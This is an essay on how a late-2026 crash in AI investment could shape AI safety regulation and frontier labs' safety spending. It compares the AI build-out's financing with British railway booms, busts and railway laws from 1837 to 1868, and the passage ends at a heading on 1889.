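# How a Crash in AI Investment Could Change Safety Regulation and AI Labs' Safety Spending

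## What an AI funding crash would be, and why railways are the comparison

An AI funding crash would be a sharp, lasting fall in the money that investors and lenders will put into AI companies, the chips they use and the data centers that house those chips. Since about 2023, that money has paid for one of the largest private construction programs in history. Companies have spent much of it before earning the income to repay it. Share prices across the industry fell hard in the autumn of 2026.

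A crash would lose investors a lot of money, and it could also affect how dangerous AI becomes. Governments are deciding how far to regulate AI. The frontier labs, which train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example), pay for most of the work on making those models safe. Regulation and safety work both depend on money, but the effects of a crash are hard to predict. It might weaken the industry's influence over legislators, or it might frighten legislators into dropping any rule that seems to threaten jobs. Labs might protect their safety teams or cut them early.

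AI has never had a crash on this scale, so its own history can't be used to check these guesses. Railways come closest. In the nineteenth century, Britain and the United States both built a huge and dangerous new technology largely with private money. Both saw the money run out (Britain after the Railway Mania of the 1840s, the United States in 1873 and again in 1893), and both passed a string of railway laws in the surrounding decades. The internet crash of 2000 is more recent and its finances look more like AI's, but railways, unlike websites, killed thousands of people. Their record therefore includes safety laws as well as financial ones, and anyone can compare the dates of the crashes, accidents and laws.

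### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Prices far above anything the assets are likely to earn, because buyers expect to resell for more | British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845 and had lost the whole gain by 1850 |
| Sector bust | A crash whose losses fall mostly on one industry and its investors | The end of the Railway Mania hurt railway shareholders most, though a wider commercial crisis in 1847 muddies the case |
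| Economy-wide crash | A crash that spreads through banks, credit and jobs to the rest of the economy | In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed while financing the Northern Pacific railroad, and a long depression followed |
| Receivership | Court-supervised running of an insolvent company, which keeps operating while its creditors rework its debts | The Union Pacific entered receivership in 1893 and its trains kept running |
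| Policy window | A short period in which a previously blocked law can pass | Parliament passed a railway safety act within three months of the Armagh train disaster of June 1889 |
| Safety regulation | Rules meant to prevent physical or large-scale harm from a technology | The US Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers and power brakes |
| Rate regulation | Rules on the prices a company may charge and whether it may charge customers differently | The US Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required "reasonable and just" rates |
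| Disclosure regulation | Rules on what companies must tell investors and how they keep their accounts | Britain's Regulation of Railways Act of 1868 imposed a standard form of accounts |

"Bubble" is the least useful word in the table because nobody can confirm a bubble until it is over. A funding crash can also happen without one, since lenders can panic about a sound business.

Discussions of crashes and regulation tend to conflate three kinds of regulation, which cover pricing, financial reporting and safety. A law that stops a railroad from charging a farmer more than an oil refiner regulates pricing, and one that makes it publish honest accounts regulates financial reporting, but neither keeps trains from colliding. Similarly, a government could respond to a crash in AI investment with detailed rules on how cloud companies account for their leases, and still not require anyone to test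 a dangerous model before release. Whether regulation that follows a crash improves safety depends almost entirely on which kind it is.

### Who pays for the build-out

Most of the spending comes from a few very large cloud companies, called hyperscalers: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and, smaller and weaker than the others, Oracle. The rating agency S&P expects six companies to spend more than $7 trillion on data centers and AI from 2025 through 2030 (EconoTimes, *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*, 2026). The European Central Bank (ECB) cites a lower forecast of about $5.5 trillion by 2030 for America's biggest technology firms (Croucher, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, 2026).

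For years these companies paid for their data centers out of profits. But the ECB found that free cash flow, the cash a business brings in from its operations minus what it spends on buildings and equipment, turned negative in 2026 for most of the American hyperscalers. They borrow to cover the shortfall. *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026) summarizes the US Federal Reserve's November stability report. Borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt rose from under 6 percent of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026.

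Those figures cover only what is reported as debt, and a good deal is not. Usually, a hyperscaler signs a long contract to use a data center that somebody else will own, and the owner borrows against the promised payments from banks, bond investors or private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies). The hyperscaler then owes money for years to come, but under US accounting rules it does not record the lease on its balance sheet until the building goes into use. For Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana, a joint venture 80 percent owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital kept the whole debt off Meta's balance sheet (Lichtenberg 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

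The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of these promises at eight companies as of mid-2026: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic. The Federal Reserve, using a different method and a list of seven companies, counted more than $3 trillion. By comparison, debt on the balance sheets of seven technology companies was a little over $800 billion. The ECB expects that if earnings disappoint, the off-balance-sheet part will gradually move onto balance sheets and credit ratings will suffer as it does. Mark Habib of S&P has said that the hyperscalers may carry more AI debt than public information shows, so these totals could be too low.

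Neoclouds are companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. They are smaller than the hyperscalers and usually heavily indebted. In October the yield on the 2031 bonds of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, passed 16 percent, a level that lenders normally demand only from companies in distress. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63 percent for the chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years. Investors wanted that yield even though Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032.

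Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave is part of a wider pattern of suppliers investing in their own customers. Nvidia holds stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus for OpenAI. Alphabet and Amazon own parts of Anthropic and book gains in their earnings when its value rises. Chipmakers also guarantee the resale value of the chips that serve as collateral for their customers' loans. This support returns to the supplier as chip orders, which raise its reported sales and the value of both firms. None of this is fraudulent in itself, and the chips are real, but the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warned in his foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that these loops make it difficult to judge how much real demand there is. The arrangement also concentrates losses, because a supplier whose customer fails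 loses a buyer, writes down a stake and has to pay on a guarantee, all in the same quarter.

### The falls of October and November 2026

Credit and chip stocks weakened first. Nvidia's market value reached a record of about $5.7 trillion on October 6, then fell for seven straight weeks. By November 4 the Nasdaq, the technology-heavy US share index, was roughly 7 percent below its October record, even after a rally the day after the midterm elections.

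The rally lasted one day. Voters had backed limits on data centers in many places, and investors sold on Thursday, November 5. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 4.4 percent, its worst day since April 2025, and the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Nvidia lost 9.3 percent and its rival AMD lost 17.3 percent. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2 and 4 percent.

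The gap between weak and strong companies was even wider over the whole week. *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?* (Baker, 2026) reports that the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell 15.4 and 16 percent and Oracle fell 11.2 percent, while Amazon rose 7.9 percent and Alphabet and Microsoft rose slightly. Dean Baker, an economist, thinks votes against data centers hurt companies whose only business is data centers, and may even have helped the hyperscalers by giving them a reason to spend less. That is plausible, though Baker warned that it may assume markets are more rational than they are.

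Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19 at $83 each, in the largest initial public offering ever, and the price reached $115.10 that day. Chipmakers still fell on the day of the debut as investors braced for higher interest rates, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026). On Friday, November 20, Nvidia fell 14 percent, Anthropic fell 8.5 percent to $88.91, and the Nasdaq fell 5.3 percent, which wiped out its gains for the year. Over the week, the Nasdaq lost 10 percent and the S&P 500 lost 8.6 percent, according to *美股收盘：AI交易遭遇猛烈抛售，纳指重挫5%，英伟达狂泻14%* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Nvidia had lost 47.5 percent since October 6, as Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*.

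Some of this was specific to Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 over a personal scandal that also involved national security, and Reuters reported on November 20 that the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into the company's accounting. Croucher argues that one company's crisis cannot explain a repricing of the whole market, and the neocloud and Oracle figures from two weeks earlier support that.

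| Close of trading | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Nasdaq against its October record |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 5, two days after the midterms | 7,354 | 24,315 | 12% below |
| November 20, the day after Anthropic listed | 6,910 | 22,618 | 18% below |
| November 27, after a rebound | 7,297 | 24,130 | 13% below |
| December 4 | 7,297 | 24,187 | 12% below |

The rebound began on Monday, November 23, when Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. By the end of that week the S&P 500 had gained 5.6 percent and Anthropic had climbed back to $91.88, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). The rebound has gone no further since. On December 4 AI shares fell again after reports that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months, at about $50 billion a year, and was nearly 20 percent below the company's target for the quarter. Nvidia lost 7.8 percent and Oracle fell to its lowest price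 in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The Nasdaq has recovered about a third of its losses.

A funding crash also requires a fall in the money going into AI, and the evidence for that is thinner. Minevich quotes a tracking site's totals for global AI funding in 2026, which fell from $239.1 billion in the first quarter to $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. But a handful of giant deals can swing such totals, and the series ends before the November falls in share prices. Borrowing was still running at a record pace in October. Since then, Nvidia has promised to be "disciplined and selective" about backing its customers' data centers, and Microsoft has canceled an agreement to rent computing power from Oracle. So as of early December 2026, share prices have fallen sharply and credit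 has tightened somewhat. A funding crash has to last, so we will need next year's figures to tell whether this is one.

### How far the losses would travel

It is unclear whether an AI funding crash would stay inside the industry. The November falls looked mostly like the start of a bust confined to the sector. The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that on December 4 more stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell even as the index dropped, because the losses were concentrated in a few very large AI companies. Losses were broader in the week of November 20, when the Dow Jones index, which leans less on technology, fell 8 percent.

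Banks are the classic route from a sector bust to an economy-wide crash, and they are exposed to this boom. The Federal Reserve found that the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data center developers, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in AI finance, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Expected losses are a separate measure, and a loan to Microsoft carries less risk than a loan to a neocloud. The Federal Reserve judged the banking system sound in the same report. The direct risk is smaller in Europe. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, wrote to two members of the European Parliament on November 6 that euro-area exposure to AI debt "remains low for now" and that she expected a shock to arrive mainly through falling share prices and market contagion (Lagarde,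 2026).

A crash may hurt the economy more directly through lost spending than through bank failures. The Associated Press attributes most of the current growth in the American economy to AI construction by big technology firms and spending by well-off households. A crash would stop the construction and shrink the share portfolios behind much of that household spending, even if no bank failed. The kind of damage also affects legislation, because people who have lost their jobs tend to ask for different laws than people who have lost their savings. American railroad history has examples of both.

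### How large the build-out is next to the railways

Economic historians usually estimate that British railway construction peaked in 1847 at about 7 percent of national income. Commonly quoted figures for American railroads in the boom years range from about 2 to 6 percent. S&P's forecast for AI works out to nearly $1.2 trillion a year. American national income is a little over $30 trillion and will be larger by 2030, so that is between 3 and 4 percent, roughly half the British peak and well within the American range. Matching the British peak would take more than $2 trillion in a single year. The Federal Reserve thinks the pace of AI investment may soon pass that of the 1990s telecom boom.

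Published estimates vary widely around numbers like these, mostly because they count different things. Some include everything the hyperscalers spend, which for Amazon includes warehouses, while others try to isolate AI. Hyperscalers build all over the world, so dividing their total spending by American income alone overstates the ratio. Leaving out the data centers that hyperscalers lease from outside investors understates it, but adding those leases to the hyperscalers' own spending risks counting the same building twice. An imported chip counts as investment in GDP but is then subtracted as an import, so AI's share of investment looks larger than its contribution to growth.

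The railway figures are no more certain. Nineteenth-century national income figures are later estimates. One historian may count the money that companies called in from shareholders and another the money they spent on construction, and either may include or exclude land and legal costs. Using the peak year instead of a ten-year average can change the result by a factor of two or more. The numbers support little more than the conclusion that AI investment is comparable to railway investment, and probably somewhat smaller than the British peak.

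### Where the comparison breaks down

The economist Shane Greenstein has stressed that track lasts for decades and AI chips for only a few years. Suppose $100 billion of track loses its value evenly over forty years and $100 billion of chips over five. The track loses $2.5 billion a year and the chips lose $20 billion. If funding stops completely for five years, the track keeps seven-eighths of its value, while the chips are obsolete. The data center's building, power connection and cooling do last, which narrows the gap. A receiver could run a bankrupt railroad for years while lawyers argued and still have the line at the end, whereas a receiver for a neocloud would be running down its main asset the whole time.

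Carlota Perez, whose work on technological revolutions describes a crash as the usual turning point between speculation and wide use, makes a different objection. She argues that data centers are production capacity, not infrastructure. A railway is a network that any farmer or factory can ship on, and after a bust it keeps serving businesses that had no part in the boom. Perez sees a data center as closer to a steel mill, which makes a product for its owner. Her view is open to challenge, since cloud companies rent computing to anyone, and the telecom networks of the 1990s came into wide use only after many of their builders had gone bankrupt. But if Perez is right, a crash might leave behind less that the public relies on, and so give governments less reason to regulate it as a public service.

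The third difference is who is spending. A railroad company had little besides its line, so when the line failed, the company failed too. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have older businesses that earn huge profits, so they could survive writing off many data centers. Baker notes that Oracle is the only hyperscaler without such a cushion. The railroad pattern of mass insolvency fits the neoclouds, and possibly the independent frontier labs, far better than it fits the companies doing most of the building.

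An insolvent company can become judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm it might cause, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less. A crash could produce several such companies while their models were still running. It could also leave no budget for lab safety spending, which is the staff, computing power and money that a frontier lab uses to find and reduce the dangers of its models. The railway record and the later crashes may offer evidence on whether an AI funding crash would help or hinder oversight of the technology, and on what would happen to lab safety spending.

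## Britain, 1837 to 1868: railway inspectors, the Railway Mania and a commission that was abolished

Investors piled into British railways in the mid-1830s, the mid-1840s and the early 1860s, and share prices fell hard after each boom. Parliament passed its general railway Acts over the same thirty years, but the link between the crashes and the laws is mostly weak. Accidents and the growing number of open lines explain the safety laws better than any crash does. The crashes did lead to an accounting law, but it took two crashes and almost twenty years.

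### The first boom and the first inspectors

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830 and made money, and by 1835 promoters were raising capital for lines all over the country. At the peak, investors committed more than 8 percent of a year's national output to railways, and cost overruns later doubled the bill, according to *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010). Share prices collapsed in the financial crisis of late 1836 and 1837. A worse crisis came in 1839, when the Bank of England needed an emergency loan from the Bank of France. By January 1840 the principal lines, excluding the three best established, had raised £18.0 million from shareholders but were worth £14.9 million on the stock market.

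Building continued anyway, because railway shareholders had committed to pay for their shares in instalments. A buyer put down a small deposit, perhaps £2 on a £50 share, and owed the rest in calls of a few pounds every few months during construction. Some owners paid other people to take their shares so they could escape the calls. Railway investment was heaviest in 1838 and 1839, after the collapse in prices, and it stayed above 1 percent of national output in every year from 1837 to 1843. Then the lines opened and began to earn money. Average dividends at 52 established railways reached 4.3 percent by early 1843 and 7.3 percent by July 1847, when a safe government bond paid a little over 3 percent. Because funding continued after share prices crashed in 1837, Parliament did not have a failed industry to deal with.

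It did leave Parliament with a lot of new railway. The Commons appointed a railway committee in November 1837 and another every year after that, one MP recalled in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The *Railway Regulation Act 1840*, which became law on August 10, opens with its reason, "the Safety of the public". Companies had to give the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, a month's notice before opening a line. Whenever the Board asked, they also had to report their traffic, their charges and any accident that injured someone. The Board could send inspectors to examine any railway, but it could not appoint anyone who had been a railway director, or had held a paid post with a railway company, within the previous year.

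The inspectors could examine a line and report on it, but the Board had no power to act on what they found. Even if an inspector thought a bridge was about to collapse, the company could open the line once its month's notice had ended.

On December 24, 1841, a Great Western train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading, killing nine people, most of them workmen riding in low-sided open wagons. Seven months later, on July 30, Parliament closed the gap in the inspectors' powers with the *Railway Regulation Act 1842*. It is hard to know whether Sonning alone changed any votes, since the Act's preamble gives public safety as its reason and names no accident. If an inspector reported in writing that a line could not open safely because it was unfinished or poorly staffed and equipped, the Board could now postpone the opening for up to a month. It could repeat the order after each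 new inspection for as long as the danger lasted. An order was not binding unless the company received a copy of the inspector's report. A company that defied an order owed £20 a day.

Companies also had to notify the Board within 48 hours of any accident that seriously injured a member of the public. The Board could demand fuller reports on serious accidents even if nobody was hurt, and courts could not use those reports as evidence. Keeping the reports out of court favored the companies, but it presumably also made them more candid.

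Britain passed a railway safety law in 1842, during a deep depression, but there is little sign that hard times helped it pass. The boom mattered more than the crash, though its effect was delayed. Lines funded by money that investors had promised in 1836 opened around 1840, exposing passengers to fatal accidents.

### What the railway companies did to Gladstone's bill

By 1844 the lines from the 1830s were profitable and promoters had returned. Parliament authorized 805 miles of new railway that year, up from 91 in 1843. MPs now worried about monopoly, since a town with one railway had to pay whatever that railway charged. William Gladstone, the future prime minister and then president of the Board of Trade, proposed a committee to look into it. Twelve of the members he proposed were railway directors or shareholders.

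Even so, the committee produced a fairly bold scheme. Under its resolutions, which The Peel Web reprints, the government could act once a new line's profits had reached a set percentage after a set number of years. It could either buy the line or cut the fares and use public money to top up the shareholders' profits to that percentage.

The companies fought the bill that followed. On one day several MPs presented 29 petitions against it from railway companies, according to Hansard. Charles Russell, an MP and chairman of the Great Western, complained that Gladstone had nearly promised a bill the companies approved of. John Bright, the free trader, attacked the "extraordinary powers" in Hansard's account of a later sitting. According to Hansard's *Railways Bill*, Edward Strutt, who later ran the government's railway department, said that ministers and the companies had each made a concession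 to settle the matter, after which the companies let the bill through.

Irish Statute Book's *Railway Regulation Act 1844* contains the terms they settled on. Once a new line was 21 years old, the Treasury could lower its fares if profits had passed 10 percent, provided that it guaranteed the shareholders 10 percent from then on. It could also buy the line for 25 times its average annual profit. The companies' gain seems to be in the fourth section, which barred the Treasury from giving notice of either step until Parliament had passed a further Act to authorize the money. Parliament never passed one. This requirement left the scheme with little force, because Parliament could always have passed an Act to cut fares or buy a railway anyway.

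The clauses on cheap trains survived and took effect at once. A company under the Act had to run at least one train each weekday with fares of no more than a penny a mile, an average speed of at least 12 miles an hour, and seats and protection from the weather for its passengers. Older companies came under the rule when they asked Parliament for new powers, which most soon did. The rule regulated fares but also made travel somewhat safer, since third-class passengers would no longer ride in open wagons like those at Sonning.

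The 1844 Act passed while profits and share prices were rising, so no crash prompted it. The companies later treated its terms as a promise that Parliament would leave them alone. Strutt replied that in May 1845, near the height of the boom, the Commons had added to every new railway bill a clause preserving Parliament's right to revise fares. Hardly any MPs objected, and the companies accepted the clause in bill after bill.

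### The Mania, and the board that was meant to sort it out

The second boom was much larger than the first. Parliament authorized 2,700 miles of railway in 1845 and a record 4,538 in 1846, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). By then share prices were already falling. The best-known index of railway shares peaked at 167.9 in the summer of 1845 and stood at 60.5 at the end of 1849, a drop of 64 percent. As in the 1830s, construction continued well after prices began to fall. Companies spent about £44 million on it in 1847, when the whole national budget was about £50 million.

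Railway investors earned poor returns. Promoters had told them that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. Actual costs were 50 to 100 percent higher, and annual revenue on the new lines was mostly between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile (Odlyzko 2012, *The Railway Mania*). One small company, the East Anglian, had promised Parliament that it would build at £8,786 a mile but spent £18,342. By 1850 railways had raised £150 million in ordinary shares, £34.7 million in preference shares (which have first claim on dividends) and £55.5 million in bonds. Ordinary shares paid an average dividend of 1.83 percent that year, though many buyers had hoped for 10 percent.

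Odlyzko names Disraeli, Gladstone, Palmerston and Peel among the investors, either directly or through close family. In December 1847, Hansard records, the MP Augustus Stafford referred to people with railway claims as a majority of the House. The remark was a jibe rather than a count, but it would not have worked if it had been obviously false.

Parliament had a way to sort good schemes from bad when the boom started. Later in 1844 the government had set up a railway board inside the Board of Trade, under Lord Dalhousie, to report on the merits of every proposed line before a committee of MPs considered it. The board's five members were nicknamed "the Five Kings". The board judged proposed routes and did not inspect track, so it was not a safety regulator, but it was the only official body in a position to tell investors and MPs that a proposed line would needlessly duplicate others.

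The board's advisory role lasted less than a year. MPs disliked being told what to think about private bills. In April 1845 one complained in Hansard that committees already overloaded with lawyers' speeches would also have to explain themselves whenever they disagreed with the board. On July 10, around the time the share index peaked, the government decided that the board would no longer give any opinion on the merits of a scheme. Dalhousie announced the change to the Lords, and Lord Brougham replied that the new arrangement was like the one a body undergoes after burial. Dalhousie also defended his record, which Hansard's *Railways and the Board of Trade* gives in detail. The board had reported on 247 schemes covering nearly 8,000 miles, and the Commons had decided 151 of them. MPs had confirmed the board's view on 123 and directly reversed it on six, all involving a dispute over track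 width. Another nine had gone a different way because circumstances changed or the rival companies struck a deal. The printed figures leave the other 13 decisions unexplained.

There are two explanations for the board's failure. Henry Labouchere, a later president of the Board of Trade, said that MPs had constantly overruled Dalhousie because his advisers were too junior to have much influence. Lord Redesdale said in the Lords in 1848 that the government had never backed its own board. Dalhousie's figures support Redesdale's explanation. MPs usually followed the board's advice, but no minister objected when they rejected it, and the government gave in when they resented having to listen to it. A year later MPs authorized a record 4,538 miles of railway with no official opinion on the merits of any line.

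### The Commissioners of Railways

After the 1846 session, many MPs wanted help with railway business. Committees of both Houses recommended a separate government department for railways, and in late August, when most members had left London, the government introduced a bill to create one. Only 66 were in the House when it passed. According to Hansard, Joseph Henley told the government that he would accept a bare transfer of the Board of Trade's existing powers but would fight anything more. The bill became law on August 28 and did little more than transfer those powers.

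The Commissioners of Railways started work on November 9, 1846, with the inspectors under them. The Act provided for five Commissioners, three of them well paid, according to British History Online's *Committee of the Privy Council for trade and plantations 1786-1870*. Ministers could justify this only because they had promised a second bill that would give the Commissioners their main duties.

Strutt, the president, introduced it in February 1847. The Commissioners would report to Parliament on each proposed line, and MPs would normally treat their findings on engineering as settled. The Commissioners would also publish each company's charges every year. They could demand figures from companies, check them against the companies' books, and order stations to keep a register of when trains arrived. The cheap trains would have to carry lights, and staff would have to remove passengers from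 an overcrowded carriage if someone complained.

Some of this was about safety, though not obviously. Strutt argued that trains often ran late because a company had too few engines and carriages, and that late trains caused accidents. He also wanted to know what companies paid their drivers and guards. If a railway with sensible rules kept having accidents, he said, it might be saving money by hiring incompetent staff. As a regulator, he wanted a way to tell whether a company's finances were making it dangerous, in the year when railway companies were spending the most and their investors were getting worried.

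The companies objected most to opening their books. They also said the penalties were traps and the whole bill broke the bargain of 1844. According to Strutt, opponents told the government they would use every procedural means to delay the bill. Ministers had already lost much of the session to the famine in Ireland. Late in the session, Strutt spent two hours explaining the bill to the House and then withdrew it.

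George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry and MP for Sunderland, thanked him. Hudson argued that companies had cut their charges by 40 percent without any help from the government, and that only about £44 million of £115 million in railway capital was paying 5 percent or more. This was an early version of an argument industries make when their profits fall, that a business under strain should not face new rules. Charles Sibthorp, an MP who hated railways, shouted that the government would not dare to bring the bill back. The government had promised to do so the next year but never did.

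In the same session, on May 24, 1847, a cast-iron bridge over the River Dee at Chester broke under a train and five people died. A government inspector had passed the bridge some months before. The government set up an inquiry into the use of iron in railway bridges, but Strutt's bill still did not pass.

### Did the bust remove the reason for having Commissioners?

Parliament created the Commissioners to deal with a surge of railway bills. They were abolished in 1851 because the surge had ended and the office had become a waste of money.

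Hansard's *The Railway Commission* records the 1848 debate on a motion by George Bankes, an MP, to abolish the Commissioners. Bankes said that supervising railways had cost the public £1,370 a year between 1842 and 1844, while the Commissioners had cost £17,000 in their first fourteen months. Gladstone supported him. He read out half a page of the Commissioners' own report about whether the Caledonian Railway had overcharged a soldier for carrying his surveying instruments, and said officials with too little to do had to invent work. Lord John Russell, the prime minister, conceded that the department had too many highly paid people for the amount of work it had.

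Their point was fair but limited, and the dates don't fit the claim that the bust kept the Commissioners weak. Ministers gave up on the wider powers in 1847, in a session when Parliament still authorized 1,354 miles of railway and construction spending was at a record high. The bill failed because the companies resisted it and the parliamentary calendar was crowded. Gladstone complained that Parliament had set up an expensive office in expectation of new duties that never arrived. Without those duties, the office would have looked overstaffed in 1848 even if the boom had continued.

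The claim also fails to distinguish advising Parliament on proposed lines from inspecting finished lines and investigating accidents on them. In the table, the mileage Parliament authorized comes from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations*, and the miles in service come from his *The Railway Mania*. The third column shows growth since the year before.

| Year | Miles Parliament authorized | Miles added to the open network | Total miles open |
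|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,700 | 296 | 2,536 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 606 | 3,142 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 803 | 3,945 |
| 1850 | 8 | 625 | 6,621 |

By 1850 the Commissioners had almost no new schemes to advise on, but companies still opened more miles that year than in 1846. Openings peaked in 1848, at 1,182 miles, three years after share prices did. Labouchere made this argument to the House, and his figures are close to Odlyzko's. He expected inspectors to deal with about 1,200 miles of new line in 1848, against 196 in 1844. The bust also created work, because companies that had run short of money or time had to apply for more time to finish their lines. The Commissioners had handled 126 of those applications.

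Lord Lansdowne described the rest of the safety work to the Lords that June, according to Hansard. The Commissioners had looked into every accident in the past year and issued special reports on 22, and companies had mostly adopted the changes the Commissioners' engineers suggested. The Commissioners had to rely largely on suggestions because the law gave them no power to order a company already running trains to change its equipment. Asked whether the government would seek more powers, Lansdowne said the time had not come.

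Bankes lost by 62 votes to 73. Hudson voted for abolition, as did Robert Stephenson, who had designed the Dee bridge, and Joseph Locke, another leading railway engineer. Robert Vernon Smith, who spoke against the motion, said there were enough railway gentlemen on the benches opposite to form a company, and assumed they would be glad to see the end of any supervision. That may be unfair to some of them. Bankes said he wanted engineers at the Board of Trade to supervise railways instead of lawyers with large salaries, and many of his supporters had no railway interests to protect.

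The crash probably did matter in the argument about money. A commercial crisis had hit Britain in October 1847. Sibthorp blamed railway speculation for it, and in 1848 the government tried and failed to raise the income tax to 5 percent. Bankes presented his motion as part of the same campaign to cut government spending. The government was also short of money because of Ireland and the army, so the railways were not the only cause. But a crash that reduces a government's income can lead to a regulator losing its budget even when nobody has changed their mind about the regulations.

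The government then let the office shrink. After Strutt resigned, Labouchere became the Commissioners' unpaid president while keeping his job at the Board of Trade. When one of the salaried Commissioners left in 1848, nobody replaced him. By August 1850 the Commons was voting the office £7,946 for the year, and a committee had recommended abolishing it. Labouchere told MPs, according to Hansard, that economy was "the very least part of the subject". He still brought in the abolition bill the next year, and the Act passed on August 7, 1851.

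The *Railway Regulation Act, 1851* (Irish Statute Book) gave all the Commissioners' powers back to the Board of Trade. The inspectors kept their jobs and their powers, including the power to delay a line's opening. Henry Parris's *Government and the Railways in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1965) is organized around the same continuity, with chapters on the Railway Department from 1840, Dalhousie's board, the Commissioners, and then the Railway Department again from 1851 to 1867.

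The bust helped end a separate department that the railway companies had already stopped from doing most of what its founders intended, but safety inspection continued. The rules the companies disliked most, on fares and open books, failed while investors were still putting large sums into railways.

### Hudson's fall and the accounts nobody fixed

The Mania's one famous villain was Hudson, a former draper from York whom the newspapers called the Railway King. He ran several of the biggest companies in the country. In early 1849 his shareholders began investigating and found that he had falsified accounts and taken company money for himself. Odlyzko quotes a phrase from one of his manipulations, "to make things pleasant", which people used for decades to mean cooking the books. Charlotte Brontë had put most of her small inheritance into one of his lines, the York and North Midland. Its shares,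 which had cost £50 and once reached £120, were down to £20 by the end of 1849.

Odlyzko thinks that Hudson was more of a scapegoat than a cause. New lines had cost too much and earned too little, which would have ruined investors even with honest accounts. Dishonest accounts only hid the problem for a while. One common method relied on the fact that new shares earned no dividend until the whole branch they financed was open. Suppose a company with 100 miles of line was building another 200 with money from new shares, and 250 miles were open in total. It could count the income from all 250 miles but pay dividends only on the shares that had financed 150. The old shareholders got a handsome dividend, and the company looked healthier than it was. Shareholders sometimes voted for this knowingly, and there were no accounting standards against it.

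This was a good opportunity for disclosure regulation, because investors had lost heavily, many of them could vote, and a culprit, Hudson, sat in Parliament. In 1848, before anyone had exposed Hudson, the Lords had passed a bill for an official audit of railway accounts, but the Commons had rejected it. In 1849 a Lords committee under Lord Monteagle, a former chancellor, took evidence on how railway companies kept their books. The Lords passed a second audit bill that year, but it too failed to become law. A Mr. Locke put forward a third bill in April 1851, which also failed, although he told the Commons, according to Hansard, that the facts behind it were so notorious that he hardly needed to go over them.

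It isn't clear why a crash and a scandal in the same year didn't produce an accounting law. The easy explanation is the railway interest in the Commons, and the 1848 vote fits it. Odlyzko's account suggests another explanation. If everyone believed that a few crooks had caused the disaster, removing them would have seemed enough. Shareholders had also started to protect themselves by watching their directors more closely and hiring professional accountants to check the books.

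### Overend, Gurney and the Act of 1868

British investors came out of the 1840s wary of ordinary railway shares, but they still trusted railway bonds and preference shares, which had paid about 5 percent in 1850 with almost no defaults. Parliament had kept those safe by limiting how much a railway could borrow, mainly to make sure that companies finished and ran the lines for which they had taken people's land. In the 1860s building contractors, helped by lawyers and finance companies, found ways around the limits. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) describes how they sold investors securities that were riskier than the buyers thought. The value of preference shares in issue rose from £67.9 million in 1860 to £124.3 million in 1865. The network grew from about 10,000 miles to about 15,000 over the decade, and hardly anyone realized how much of it was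 financed by hidden debt.

In May 1866 Overend, Gurney, a big London finance house, collapsed. The panic was so bad that the government let the Bank of England exceed its legal limit on issuing notes. Railway shares fell again in early 1867, by almost as much, when investors realized that several large railways had been hiding trouble. Industry leaders asked the government to step in, and this time it refused.

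Parliament did give railways narrower help through the Railway Companies Act of 1867, which stopped creditors from seizing a railway's engines and carriages to recover a debt. Creditors could ask a court to appoint a receiver instead.

The Regulation of Railways Act, passed on July 31, 1868, made every company publish half-yearly accounts in the same standard form, so that shareholders could compare railways. This was more or less what reformers had wanted since 1848. It is hard to prove why the second crash led to an accounting law when Hudson's had not, but the two differed in some ways. The later losses reached people who had bought preference shares and bonds because they were supposed to be safe. Hidden debts also turned up at many companies at once, which made it harder to blame one person.

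The 1868 Act also required companies to give passengers a way to call the train's staff on any train that ran more than 20 miles without stopping. This safety rule was a response to passengers' fear of being shut in with a stranger, which dated from July 1864, when a robber murdered Thomas Briggs, a banker, in a locked compartment on the North London Railway. It had nothing to do with Overend, Gurney. Parliament let the companies decide for themselves about brakes and signals until 1889, although failures of brakes and signals killed far more people than murderers did.

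## Britain, 1889: a safety law that followed an accident and not a crash

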